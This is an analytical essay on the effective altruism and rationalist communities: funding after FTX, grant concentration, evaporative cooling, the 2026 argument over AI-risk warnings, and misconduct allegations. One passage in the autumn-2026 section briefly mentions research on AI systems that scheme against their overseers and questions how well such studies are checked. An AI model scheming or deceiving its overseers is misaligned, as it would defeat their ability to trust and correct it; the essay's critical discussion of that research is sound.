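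In "Democratising Risk", released in December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach to existential risk. This approach defines existential risk by the loss of a vast, technologically advanced future, and treats dangers one at a time, mostly with technical remedies. They thought that a small, unrepresentative group had made it dominant, and that decisions about humanity's survival needed a wider range of methods and more democratic control. Cremer (2023) recalls in *How effective altruists ignored risk* that by 2021 disagreeing with some of the movement's core assumptions had become exhausting.

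Cremer and Kemp published the 28th version of their paper. More than twenty people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. Cremer and Kemp reported that they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. They said that some people, many of them senior scholars in the field, had told them the techno-utopian approach did not exist and had then tried to stop publication, mainly for fear of offending funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether that fear was justified. Others accused them of poor scholarship and bad intentions. Plenty of people with a weak paper would describe tough reviewers in similar terms, but reviewers don't normally worry about offending funders.

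MacAskill replied publicly that the account pained him, and he offered to fund serious criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. The anonymous critics later accepted that funders made such offers sincerely, but did not think the offers settled the matter. Applicants see which projects win grants, and the critics could think of few, if any, deep criticisms among them. But grant records list only winners, so they can't show whether funders reject critics or critics never apply.

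### FTX and the people who vouched

Bankman-Fried owed much of his early standing in effective altruism to its leaders. As a student he took up MacAskill's idea of earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate the money. Once he was rich, 80,000 Hours published a three-and-a-half-hour interview with him, and people often asked for his views on subjects from AI safety to theories of history. Nick Beckstead, a trustee of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, ran the Future Fund, and MacAskill advised it. In spring 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill messaged him to suggest Bankman-Fried as a partner. Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" Anonymous critics objected that the deal would have taken a great deal of money from other EA projects, and that MacAskill and Bankman-Fried had apparently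 decided on it alone.

These endorsements depended on one another, as in the five-person example. Many effective altruists trusted Bankman-Fried because MacAskill and 80,000 Hours did. But some people had better evidence. In 2018 a group of early employees left his trading firm, Alameda Research, after a dispute over how he ran it, and journalists later reported that some of them had warned senior effective altruists about him.

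New money had changed the movement's habits even before the collapse. Student organisers drew high salaries for work that students elsewhere do for free, and some groups held retreats in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters. In May 2022, MacAskill warned in *EA and the current funding situation* that the movement could use its new wealth badly, for instance by supporting harmful projects or damaging its own culture. He also thought that doing too little with the money would be a failure.

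FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the Future Fund's staff resigned at once. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The economist Tyler Cowen noted that hardly anyone at the Future Fund had foreseen the danger to the fund itself, and doubted that such people could foresee the end of humanity. The anonymous critics quote him with approval. His comparison is unfair in one respect, because professional investors with far better access to the accounts missed the fraud too. The criticism is fairer when applied to the warnings from 2018, since outside investors may never have heard them.

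The 2022 EA Survey was already open when FTX collapsed, and in December its team added questions about the crisis, which 1,312 people answered. On average, they rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower than they remembered it being at the start of November, and the median fell from 8 to 7 out of 10. Memory could exaggerate that drop, but ratings of current satisfaction also fell after the news broke, from slightly above the 2020 level to below it.

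The crisis damaged trust in the movement's people more than trust in its ideas. It gave 58 per cent of respondents concerns about the core EA organisations, 55 per cent about the community and its norms, 48 per cent about the organisations' leaders and 25 per cent about EA principles. About 31 per cent had lost substantial trust in EA's public figures, and 38 per cent said they were less likely to associate with the movement. Large majorities still tended to trust Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, listed here from most to least trusted.

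After the collapse, 39 per cent of respondents wanted the community to look very different and 42 per cent did not. Less engaged respondents wanted change more, averaging about 4.2 on a seven-point scale against 3.7 for the highly engaged. People who prioritised global poverty also wanted it more than those who prioritised longtermist causes. The less engaged can leave more easily, and some of the angriest members had probably left before the survey reached them. If so, the collapse drove away some of the people who would have pressed hardest for reform.

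### Who should decide?

Cremer concluded from FTX's collapse that institutions must limit the risks people take, because good character is too unreliable a safeguard. She proposed that effective altruists make funding decisions collectively within five years. They would start with small sums, let randomly chosen members review an existing committee's grants, and weigh expert opinion in each decision. The anonymous critics also proposed assemblies of randomly chosen members for large strategic questions, strict rules on conflicts of interest, and equal votes on the EA Forum.

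*The EA community does not own its donors' money* is the main reply to proposals that the community vote on how the money is spent. The money belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna and other donors, who are free to spend it on something else if a vote goes against them. It is also unclear who would vote. Members could qualify by reading certain books, attending conferences, working at an organisation or donating a given sum, and each rule would give power to different people. Another reader argued that British voters would probably cut foreign aid and spend more on pets, and that effective altruists voting together would likewise spend worse than their specialists do. This argument assumes that the specialists spend well, but the critics' complaint is that nobody outside the specialists' circle checks their results.

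One commenter on *The EA community does not own its donors' money* argued that the community does have a partial claim to that money. The commenter reasoned that people who chose poorly paid work for good causes gave up income just as donors did, and that the few who got rich for the movement's sake were partly lucky, since others tried and failed. The commenter guessed that a split of roughly 70 to 30 in the donors' favour would be fairer than one based on salaries alone, and might still give the workers too little. The argument has some moral force but no legal force, and a donor who disagrees can stop giving.

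Defenders also doubted that the movement was closed to criticism. One reader of *Doing EA Better* asked for a single example of a good "deep critique" that had not received proper attention. A commenter on *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* discussed an essay in which the philosopher Alice Crary calls the movement a case of moral corruption. The commenter thought effective altruists rejected such essays because the arguments were bad, and that no movement would eagerly fund people who call it corrupt. This is reasonable about Crary, but it doesn't address the critics' example from the movement's own criticism contest, where an entrant warned under a pseudonym about taking cryptocurrency billionaires' money and won nothing. Another member posted a comment giving reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried in particular, then deleted it after it was heavily downvoted.

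The reforms that followed were mostly legal and managerial. The umbrella charity Effective Ventures, which then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, paid nearly 27 million dollars to FTX's bankruptcy estate. MacAskill and Beckstead left its boards, and in 2023 the charity decided to split up so that each project could have its own trustees. The split dealt with an older complaint. *Bad Omens in current EA Governance* had pointed out that Effective Ventures recommended its own funds to donors, and that one of those funds had paid 177,000 dollars to another Effective Ventures project in July 2021.

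Large grants did not come under collective control. The EA Forum has let its users vote on how to divide a small donation fund, an experiment of roughly the size Cremer suggested as a first step. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) reports that the Centre for Effective Altruism has taken over EA Funds, so the organisation that runs the main conferences now also hands out grants.

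### Money and jobs in 2026

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and presented the new name as part of a plan to work with more donors. It directed over 1 billion dollars in 2025, more than 50 per cent above the year before. Over 200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, so the couple still supplied about four-fifths.

Moore (2026) estimates in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* that Coefficient Giving and GiveWell together account for about 80 per cent of the money that effective giving organisations move. GiveWell's share was about 490 million dollars. These figures imply that the total was around 1.9 billion dollars, that more than half passed through Coefficient Giving, and that roughly two-fifths came from one couple. The figures are rough, partly because the two organisations overlap. For example,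 GiveWell reports that Coefficient Giving has set aside 175 million dollars for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026.

Trends in funding are harder to establish than shares. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) first described a steady decline in grants since the collapse of FTX. Readers then supplied figures for funders that the tally had left out, and the author withdrew the conclusion. One reader pointed out that many kinds of funders give to charities that effective altruists would support, and that most of the money may come from grantmakers missing from the tally. Any total therefore depends on which funders the compiler includes.

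In AI safety, the largest funder has a wider lead over the others. The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives these rough figures for the largest donors, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
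| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |

Coefficient Giving supplied about three-quarters of the 2025 total and is forecast to supply a little over half of the 2026 total. The forecasts may be too high. Berger wrote in March 2026 that the organisation's AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because its staff might spend their time building new organisations that would absorb more money later. Some money is also counted twice, since the larger funders give to the smaller ones.

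More money has not made the jobs easy to get. Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety research rose from 46 million dollars in 2024 to 157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, and it planned to hire about 70 people in 2026. Yet MATS, a training programme that it supports, admits only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, or one in every 14 to 25. MATS reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni now work full time in AI safety and security. (Berger's letter discloses that his wife joined its staff in December 2025.)

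Employers' estimates may explain why so many good applicants fail. Organisations at the 2024 forum put a median value of about $95,000 on their second choice for a junior post. That is close to the cost of making a hire, so leaving the post empty could be as sensible as hiring the runner-up. Attendees most wanted people who could lead, manage, work in government or deal with the media, and rated many technical skills lower. They also agreed strongly that AI safety should include many more people with no interest in effective altruism, which would weaken the link between a job in the field and standing in the movement.

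Coefficient Giving wants to hire some people who could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company, and it does not expect to match that pay.

Staff at these companies may also become the next large donors. In *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, jenn (2025) observed that many people in the AI industry know effective altruism and intend to give to its causes, and that a stock market listing by Anthropic would make much more money available. Such donors would reduce the movement's dependence on one couple. But their wealth depends on the value of companies that AI safety researchers are supposed to judge, as does that of the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI.

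## Insiders and outsiders

Jobs and grants gave people reasons to associate with effective altruism, and the collapse of FTX gave many of them reasons to distance themselves. Because the movement had no formal membership, they could do so by changing how they described themselves.

### Labels at the edge

People who call themselves "EA-adjacent" or "rationalist-adjacent" share a community's ideas, friends or employers but don't use its name for themselves. Post-rationalists often used to call themselves rationalists. Many of them meet on the social network X under the label "TPOT", short for "this part of Twitter", which doesn't commit anyone to a belief.

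People who call themselves adjacent can go to the parties and apply for the grants without answering for Bankman-Fried, and can reject longtermism without seeming to betray anyone. The label also helps people who advise governments or work at AI companies, where a known link to either community may hurt their credibility. Gyges sees this as evasion, and complains that people at the core of the movement call themselves "rationalist adjacent". Some surely do so to protect themselves. But the many people who answered "sorta" in the LessWrong census had little to gain from hedging, so most people near the edge are probably describing themselves accurately.

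People also get labels they didn't choose. The blogger Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, recalls that Scott Alexander drew a map of the blogs around him and put Rao's own, Ribbonfarm, in a corner marked "postrationalist". Readers who had outgrown rationalism, or had interests beyond it, then began to move to Ribbonfarm. Rao calls his rationalist friends "friends with footnotes": he likes them and respects their integrity, but rejects their basic ideas and feels no duty to defend them. People at the edge of a community understand it better than strangers do but have more to lose by criticising it, and for years Rao mostly kept his disagreement private for the sake of the friendships.

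Rao avoids arguments about membership by writing about an "EA formation", which includes anyone shaped by the movement's ideas and methods, whatever they call themselves. Nobody can then escape criticism by switching labels, but the critic decides who counts, and a person who objects has no way to prove they don't belong.

### When the moderates leave

In his December 2007 essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", Yudkowsky described how departures can make a group more extreme. When the fastest atoms escape from a gas, the remaining gas is colder, even though none of the remaining atoms has slowed down. Similarly, when a group suffers an embarrassment, its doubters leave first. The remaining members are more extreme on average, and they no longer hear the arguments that restrained them.

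Evaporative cooling can shift a group's average opinion without anyone changing their mind. Suppose nine members put the chance of some disaster at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90 per cent, for an average of 50. After a scandal, anyone more than 25 points below the average feels out of place and leaves. The members at 10 and 20 go first, which raises the average to 60. The member at 30 is now too far below the average and also leaves, which raises it to 65. The member at 40 is exactly 25 points below that and stays, so the process stops. If people more than 25 points above the average had also left, the members at 80 and 90 would have gone at the start and the average would have stayed at 50. Evaporative cooling therefore requires that departures come mostly from one side and that too few newcomers arrive to offset them.

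Yudkowsky had in mind a flying-saucer group from the 1950s that, according to the psychologist Leon Festinger, became more fervent when a predicted flood did not come. In 2025 Thomas Kelly, drawing on Festinger's papers, argued that the group soon gave up its belief. The mechanism could still be real, but its most famous example is now in doubt.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that groups should be slow to expel dissenters, because once the oddest member has gone, the next oddest stands out instead. Sixteen months later he urged LessWrong's users to downvote freely, so that fools would not drive out the best members. Following both pieces of advice requires moderators to tell dissenters from fools, and people who quarrel over a ban usually disagree about which of the two the banned person is.

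The FTX collapse offers a rough test of whether doubters leave the movement first. The number of people answering the EA Survey's question on gender fell by two-fifths between 2022 and 2024, so many people had drifted away or stopped answering. If the doubters had gone first, those who remained should agree more strongly with the movement's ideas. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan's summary of the 2024 results, reports that average agreement has changed little since 2022. It rose modestly on two ideas, that insects may be able to feel and that digital minds will matter in future. Perhaps FTX damaged trust in the movement's people more than in its principles, and those who left believed as firmly as those who stayed. The survey also reaches different people each time, so newcomers could have hidden a shift.

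The longer trend looks more like cooling. Since 2015, only AI risk and animal welfare have risen steadily in the ratings, while climate change, mental health and nuclear security had their lowest ratings in 2024. But AI also improved enormously over those years, and 80,000 Hours, which now focuses on AI, became the main recruiter of new members. Cooling, AI progress or the change in recruitment could each have produced the trend.

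### A public face and a core

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, argues that the movement has always presented itself differently to the public and to insiders. Books and newspaper articles introduce the public to charities for the global poor. On the forums, leaders and committed members pursue an older agenda, centred on AI and existential risk, that came from transhumanists such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Vague phrases like "doing good" can describe both. The poverty work earns trust and brings in recruits, some of whom move on to what Gleiberman calls "an entirely different project".

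Gleiberman followed the movement's websites for four years, collected more than 12,000 documents and analysed 4,836 of them. She did not interview anyone, because the Centre for Effective Altruism coaches members on speaking to outsiders and she expected them to speak more frankly on the forums. She found that the movement was interested in AI from the start. She also found a 2012 remark by MacAskill that new effective altruists tend to begin with poverty or animals and are often convinced later by the arguments about existential risk.

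The evidence for concealment is weaker. All the documents were public, and 80,000 Hours has put AI at or near the top of its published list of problems since 2016. MacAskill and Todd have said publicly that most people misunderstand the movement. Gleiberman gave priority to posts by leaders and posts about how to present effective altruism, so messaging will take up a larger share of her collection than of the forums overall.

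If her argument is right, people closer to the core should favour longtermist causes more, and this can be checked with surveys. The table shows how three groups would divide the movement's resources. The attendees are the 25 leaders and funders whom Rethink Priorities surveyed at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum.

| Group, 2024 | Longtermist causes | Animals | People alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
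| All EA Survey respondents | 35.0% | 24.3% | 36.6% |
| Highly engaged respondents | 38.9% | 26.1% | 29.6% |
| Meta Coordination Forum attendees | 45.2% | 23.8% | 22.6% |

The prediction holds. Ballan reports that engagement predicted people's priorities far better than any demographic trait. But the differences among ordinary members are small, and a gap of a few points deserves little weight because the published shares for all respondents add up to about 106 per cent once other causes are included. Highly engaged members would still spend more than half of the money on animals and people alive today. Around 70 per cent of all respondents rated global health as a top or near-top priority, about the same as for AI. Gleiberman's account fits the leaders better, since they would give twice as much to longtermist causes as to people alive today.

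Defenders reply that priorities shift as people learn. A newcomer arrives knowing about malaria, hears unfamiliar arguments about AI and finds some of them good. MacAskill's remark can describe this as well as a recruitment funnel. But the survey figures would look the same if nobody had changed their mind and people who cared only about poverty had stayed at the edge or left. Jobs at EA organisations count towards high engagement, and organisations that work on AI hire people who already care about it.

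Researchers could separate these explanations by following people from their first contact with the movement. If members learn, the same people will change their answers. If the movement sorts them, their answers will stay the same and those who prioritize poverty will drop out. Researchers would also have to survey newcomers about what they thought they were joining to find out whether the movement's public image misled anyone. Evidence that members learn wouldn't show that what they learn is right. Respondents who defer to mainstream experts give AI a lower priority than those who don't.

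### Slate Star Codex and the New York Times

Outsiders also write about these communities, and in 2020 rationalists fell out with the most powerful of them, The New York Times. In June Alexander deleted his blog, Slate Star Codex, because a Times reporter planned an article about it that would print his surname, which he had tried to keep private. Alexander was a practising psychiatrist, and he worried about patients finding the blog and about his own safety. In his notice, quoted by the MetaFilter user Sokka shot first (2021) in *The New York Times vs. Slate Star Codex*, he admitted that he had kept his surname secret only imperfectly, but said this was better than having it appear in the newspaper. Lewis-Kraus (2020) reported in The New Yorker that a petition supporting him gathered more than 6,000 signatures within days. The signatories included Peter Singer, Sam Altman and the psychologist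 Steven Pinker.

The article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", came out on 13 February 2021. By then Alexander had started a new blog and published his name himself. The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* points out that the two sides were arguing about half a dozen separate questions, which some of them preferred to treat as one.

The argument for publishing Alexander's name was that newspapers normally identify the people they write about, and that anyone determined could already have found it. Alexander replied that a determined search is different from an easy one by a patient, and that his name added nothing to the story. The article also linked him to Charles Murray, who co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that suggested genes might partly explain racial gaps in IQ scores. Alexander answered that the post in question agreed with Murray about poverty but not about race.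 The computer scientist Aaronson objected in *A grand anticlimax* that the article left out what Alexander's patience with right-wing views had achieved, such as persuading some readers not to vote for Trump.

The newspaper's broader point, about the company Alexander kept, holds even if his defenders are right about his name and about Murray. Slate Star Codex had welcomed commenters whom most forums would ban, and Lewis-Kraus, who was not hostile to the blog, thought rationalists had "given safe harbor to some genuinely egregious ideas".

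The quarrel deepened a wariness that effective altruists already had. Guides from 2019 and 2020 in Gleiberman's collection advise members to consult the Centre for Effective Altruism before they talk to a journalist. This advice spares inexperienced people some embarrassment but makes what members tell outsiders less informative.

### Manifest and race science

In 2024 people argued over the guests at Manifest, a conference on forecasting and prediction markets held at Lighthaven that June. The Guardian then reported that several speakers had promoted eugenics or race science, the claim that genes make some races more intelligent than others, which most geneticists reject. One guest was the writer Richard Hanania, who had acknowledged in 2023 that he once wrote for white-nationalist websites under a pseudonym, and said he had since abandoned those views.

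The organisers replied that they had invited people for their interest in forecasting or for their other writing, that few sessions touched on race, and that Manifest was not an effective altruist event. Their supporters feared that a community that excludes speakers for their opinions will eventually exclude someone who is right. Critics answered that an invitation gives a speaker standing, whatever the reason for it. They said a Black attendee should not have to debate their own intelligence over lunch to attend a conference on prediction markets. One attendee wrote on the EA Forum about hearing such views in ordinary conversation, outside the scheduled talks.

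The two camps disagreed about decoupling, which here meant treating a guest's forecasts and opinions about race as separate matters. Organisers could do this, but guests insulted by those opinions could not.

Speaker invitations also affect who comes next time. People who stay away because of one speaker don't fill in the feedback form, so each year's organisers hear from people who mind such speakers less. This is another example of evaporative cooling, and it happens even if the organisers have no political views. The surveys contain no evidence that race science is popular among effective altruists, 70 per cent of whom place themselves on the left, though a political label is a poor guide to anyone's beliefs about genetics.

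### AI safety and AI ethics

Another boundary separates AI safety from AI ethics, whose researchers study harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring. Ethics researchers often argue that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is hurting now. Safety researchers reply that appeals to justice are hard to turn into changes to a model.

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Only 9.5 per cent of these used the vocabulary of both. Among people who had written at least two of the papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same field.

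A small group of authors provides most of the links between the two fields, but this is mostly because of the way scientists collaborate in general. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics, and the figure was still 86.4 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. A better measure of separation is the share of pairs of safety and ethics researchers who are within five co-authors of each other, which was 16.9 per cent, against 21.5 per cent with random labels. In the network as a whole, 51 per cent of authors had a mixed record, which makes it hard to describe the fields as two completely separate camps.

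The conferences also miss much of the rationalists' work, which often appears first on LessWrong or as preprints, so the gap between rationalists and AI ethics may be wider. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) did include papers from organisations such as MIRI. Among 3,550 papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They recommend starting from shared problems, and warn that confrontation without careful scholarship tends to turn into personal attacks.

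### TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Cosmists hope that humans will merge with technology and spread through space.) In a 2024 article they argued that these ideologies share people and money, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and together drive the race to build human-level AI. Gebru and Torres prefer systems built for one defined task, which engineers can test properly.

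The history is partly right, since rationalism did come out of the extropians' mailing list. Altman also supported the link to the AI race when he wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Gyges adds that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who helped fund the company.

Critics of the label object to grouping these movements together. The transhumanist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh compared it to a conspiracy theory, and pointed to a long left-wing tradition of hope in technology. Ozy Brennan, writing in the magazine Asterisk, thought the label hid disagreements that matter more than the resemblances. For example, it covers both people who want to halt AI and people who want to build it as fast as possible. Effective altruism also grew out of Singer's argument about the drowning child, which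 owes nothing to the extropians. The surveys support the critics here, because a movement in which global health rivals AI as a priority fits poorly in this group. Many respectable fields, including statistics, have eugenicists among their founders, so the charge of eugenics needs evidence about what people now believe and do.

### The argument of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned in a post that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. More than a hundred million people viewed the post within a day. Journalists soon asked where the warning came from, and Josh Marshall noted in Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* that Coxon had spent formative years in London's rationalist scene.

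The software engineer Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, gave one of the fullest versions of the argument that followed. It runs roughly like this:

1. The loudest warnings about AI and extinction come from one small subculture.
2. Friendship, money and sex tie that subculture's members together, and the same ties run through the organisations that define AI safety.
3. Outsiders can't rely on people so entangled to judge the danger.
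4. Governments should therefore not take their advice on trust.

The claim about where the warnings come from is true of Coxon and of the field's early history, but much less true now. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, came to the same worry from university careers. Roytburg and Miller counted 9,634 authors who had written only on safety, far more than the Berkeley scene could include. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or something as bad at 5 per cent. Katja Grace, who led that survey, has close ties to the rationalists, so the survey isn't a fully independent check.

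The claim about entanglement is true of the communities' core members. Transformer reported that the head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Academics also marry one another, but they seldom fund and inspect one another's work as well.

The implications of the entanglement depend on how one reads the third premise. Some critics read it as saying that strange people make false claims. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a government that ignores aviation engineers and pays bloggers with odd facial hair to study superintelligent dogs that fly drones into people. The joke works only if AI catastrophe is as unlikely as the dogs, which is the point in dispute. Marshall thinks many of the subculture's ideas are absurd, but he warns that one cannot conclude from this that "AI is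 fine".

A little arithmetic shows why he is right. A warning should change a listener's odds by

P(warning | AI is dangerous) / P(warning | AI is safe)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is dangerous. A warning from a careful panel that would raise the alarm 80 per cent of the time if AI were dangerous, and 20 per cent of the time if it were safe, should increase that estimate to about 31 per cent. A warning from a group that would raise the alarm 95 per cent of the time if AI were dangerous, and 90 per cent of the time if it were safe, should increase it only to 10.5 per cent. A listener who learns that a warning came from the second kind of group has reason to ignore it and return to 10 per cent, but not to drop to zero.

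Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, says that Coxon already feared AI before joining the companies, whereas news reports presented a programmer who took fright after seeing the work from inside. If Goertzel is right, the resignation is weaker evidence of what insiders learn there. Coxon gave up unvested shares by leaving, which shows that the fear was sincere but not that it was justified.

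Pinker and Alexander, allies in 2020, argued over whether Pinker had attacked people or their ideas. Alexander accused him of promoting claims that people fear AI because they are male, or deserve no trust because of their "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, replied that he had attacked only ideas, and stood by calling most doom scenarios preposterous. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, went back to Pinker's past forecasts. In 2023 Pinker had doubted that AI would improve exponentially, but by October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Forecasts are a fairer test than lifestyles because anyone can score them, whether or not they like the forecaster. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, traces the belief that AI will transform the world to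 cult-like ideas. But whatever its origins, people can now check much of that belief against what the models do.

The third premise is much stronger as a claim that closed networks are bad at catching their own mistakes. That would apply equally to a closed group in another profession whose members had no sexual relationships with one another. Transformer cites researchers who compared studies of "scheming" AI systems with the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which scientists who hoped that apes could talk read too much into their gestures. A small, overlapping set of authors who already expected dangerous AI wrote most of the scheming papers. When the machine-learning professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual venues, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Rao finds the same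 weakness in their reasoning. He thinks they are good at moving an estimate from 80 to 60 per cent but bad at doubting the framework that produced it.

When claims about AI are poorly checked, it is hard to tell whether the errors lean towards optimism or alarm. Commercial pressure favours optimism inside the companies, and a former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. People outside the companies who have built careers on the danger may overstate it. Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese version of Duncan's essay, puts the core at forty or fifty people who know one another, including both evaluators and the people they evaluate. It calls for compulsory disclosure of interests, independent replication and outside oversight, which are remedies for errors in either direction.

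Safety researchers' main objection to peer review is that it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science is also poor, partly because tired reviewers hand the job to chatbots. These are good reasons to publish before review, but not to skip checking afterwards, and funders could pay outsiders to do it. Disclosing funding takes little time, and Transformer did so in the same article, which mentioned that it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

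## Complaints and informal justice

The close ties that make these communities' research hard to check also make misconduct hard to deal with. A woman whose landlord gropes her can usually complain to people who don't know him. But where people live together, work together and fund one another, almost everyone she could turn to knows them both and has something to lose.

In an invented case, Nadia, a junior researcher in Berkeley, rents a room in a group house from Leo, who holds the lease. One night he gropes her. Leo also reviews applications for the fund that pays her salary.

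| Where Nadia could complain | Ties to Leo | What she risks |
|---|---|---|
| The leaseholder | Leo himself | Her room |
| Her manager | Leo's partner | Her job |
| The fund's director | Leo's colleague and former housemate | Her employer's next grant |
| Her housemates | Leo's friends, one of whom is hoping for a grant | Most of her social life |
| The police | None | Months of questioning, with little physical evidence |

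Nadia's complaint can fail even if nobody else in the table is malicious. Her manager will want the story to be false, and the hopeful housemate will want it to go away. The overlap also means that Leo could lose his home, work and friends at once over a false accusation, so even fair-minded people hesitate to act on one person's word.

### What women told journalists

In February 2023 TIME published an article based on interviews with over 30 people, including past and present members of the movement and others who lived alongside them. Seven women alleged misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Many asked for anonymity because so few people and organisations control the movement's jobs. TIME checked the women's accounts against messages from the time and with people they had told soon afterwards.

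Keerthana Gopalakrishnan said that men at informal gatherings had pressed her three times in one year to join polyamorous relationships, and had tried to shame her when she refused. She criticised the culture in a November 2022 post on the EA Forum, which she took down after one commenter called it bigoted against polyamorous people.

The most fully reported case concerned a San Francisco house where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. In late 2021 a woman accused her former boyfriend, who helped run the house, of sexual misconduct. His co-leader, who said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent, recommended that he step down. Both women said the other residents then turned on the co-leader. The man denied both allegations. He said the first came only after a messy break-up, and that his co-leader was using the accusations to control the house.

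The residents discussed what to do in a shared document. One asked how to live with a person who might have done something horrible. Another replied that 1 to 10 per cent of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, so the chance of living with such a person was between 27 and 96 per cent. These figures imply about 31 housemates:

1 − 0.99³¹ ≈ 27%, and 1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 96%

The sum is correct, but it estimates the chance that at least one of 31 people had done such a thing, and ignores the accusation the residents had against one man. If people are twenty times as likely to make an accusation when it is true as when it is false, a starting estimate of 1 per cent that he did it rises to about 17 per cent, and one of 10 per cent to about 69. Including the accusation still leaves so wide a range that the residents needed to establish the facts.

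They brought in a mediator from the community instead. The woman who ran the house recalled the mediator saying that the worst outcome would be ruining the man's career, and that they should never go to the police. The accuser felt that the mediator was strongly urging her not to report him. The mediator told TIME that they had misrepresented her words. She said she often advises against involving the police because it can retraumatise victims, and admitted that she had not handled any of the cases perfectly. In another dispute, she spoke to both sides and recommended a way forward while she was dating the accused man, though she did not consider that an official mediation.

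Another woman told TIME that an influential man had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview. She said she found she was expected to stay in his home, where he made a sexual remark to her. Owen Cotton-Barratt then publicly identified himself as the man, apologised and left the board of Effective Ventures in Britain, which issued the *EV UK board statement on Owen's resignation*. He had therefore been a trustee of the charity while acting as her recruiter and host. CEA's community health team, which takes complaints, belonged to the same charity and had already dealt with some about him. Catherine Low, a member of the team, wrote that the board had commissioned a law firm to investigate his behaviour and the team's response, while the team carried out its own review.

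Bloomberg Businessweek followed in March with interviews with eight women from the rationalist, effective altruist and AI safety research communities. The article, quoted in the LessWrong thread *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg News*, called harassment and abuse in these circles "distressingly common". Many of the women had come for the ideas and were then drawn into parties at group houses. One said people will do all sorts of crazy things if someone convinces them it will help prevent the end of the world. By then, community organizations had acted in some notorious cases; CFAR, for example, had banned Brent Dill.

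Julia Wise of the community health team told TIME that she had received roughly 20 complaints a year over seven years. She did not deny that harassment happened, but questioned how anyone could tell whether it was a problem of the movement, the Bay Area or society. The women replied that the movement's high purpose gave badly behaved members a moral shield.

### Is it worse than elsewhere?

The accounts of fifteen women who agreed to speak to reporters can establish that problems occurred, but not how common they were. Nobody appears to have published a survey that asked a representative group of members about harassment inside either community and asked a comparable group outside the same questions. The 2018 survey of Slate Star Codex readers came closest. Among the women who answered, 18 per cent of effective altruists and 20 per cent of the others reported having been sexually harassed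 at work at some time. Outside work the figures were 57 and 61 per cent. Only 99 of these women were effective altruists, so their true rate of harassment at work could plausibly be anywhere from 11 points lower to 7 points higher than that of the others. The questions also covered respondents' whole lives, including the years before they joined the community, and the comparison group read the same blog.

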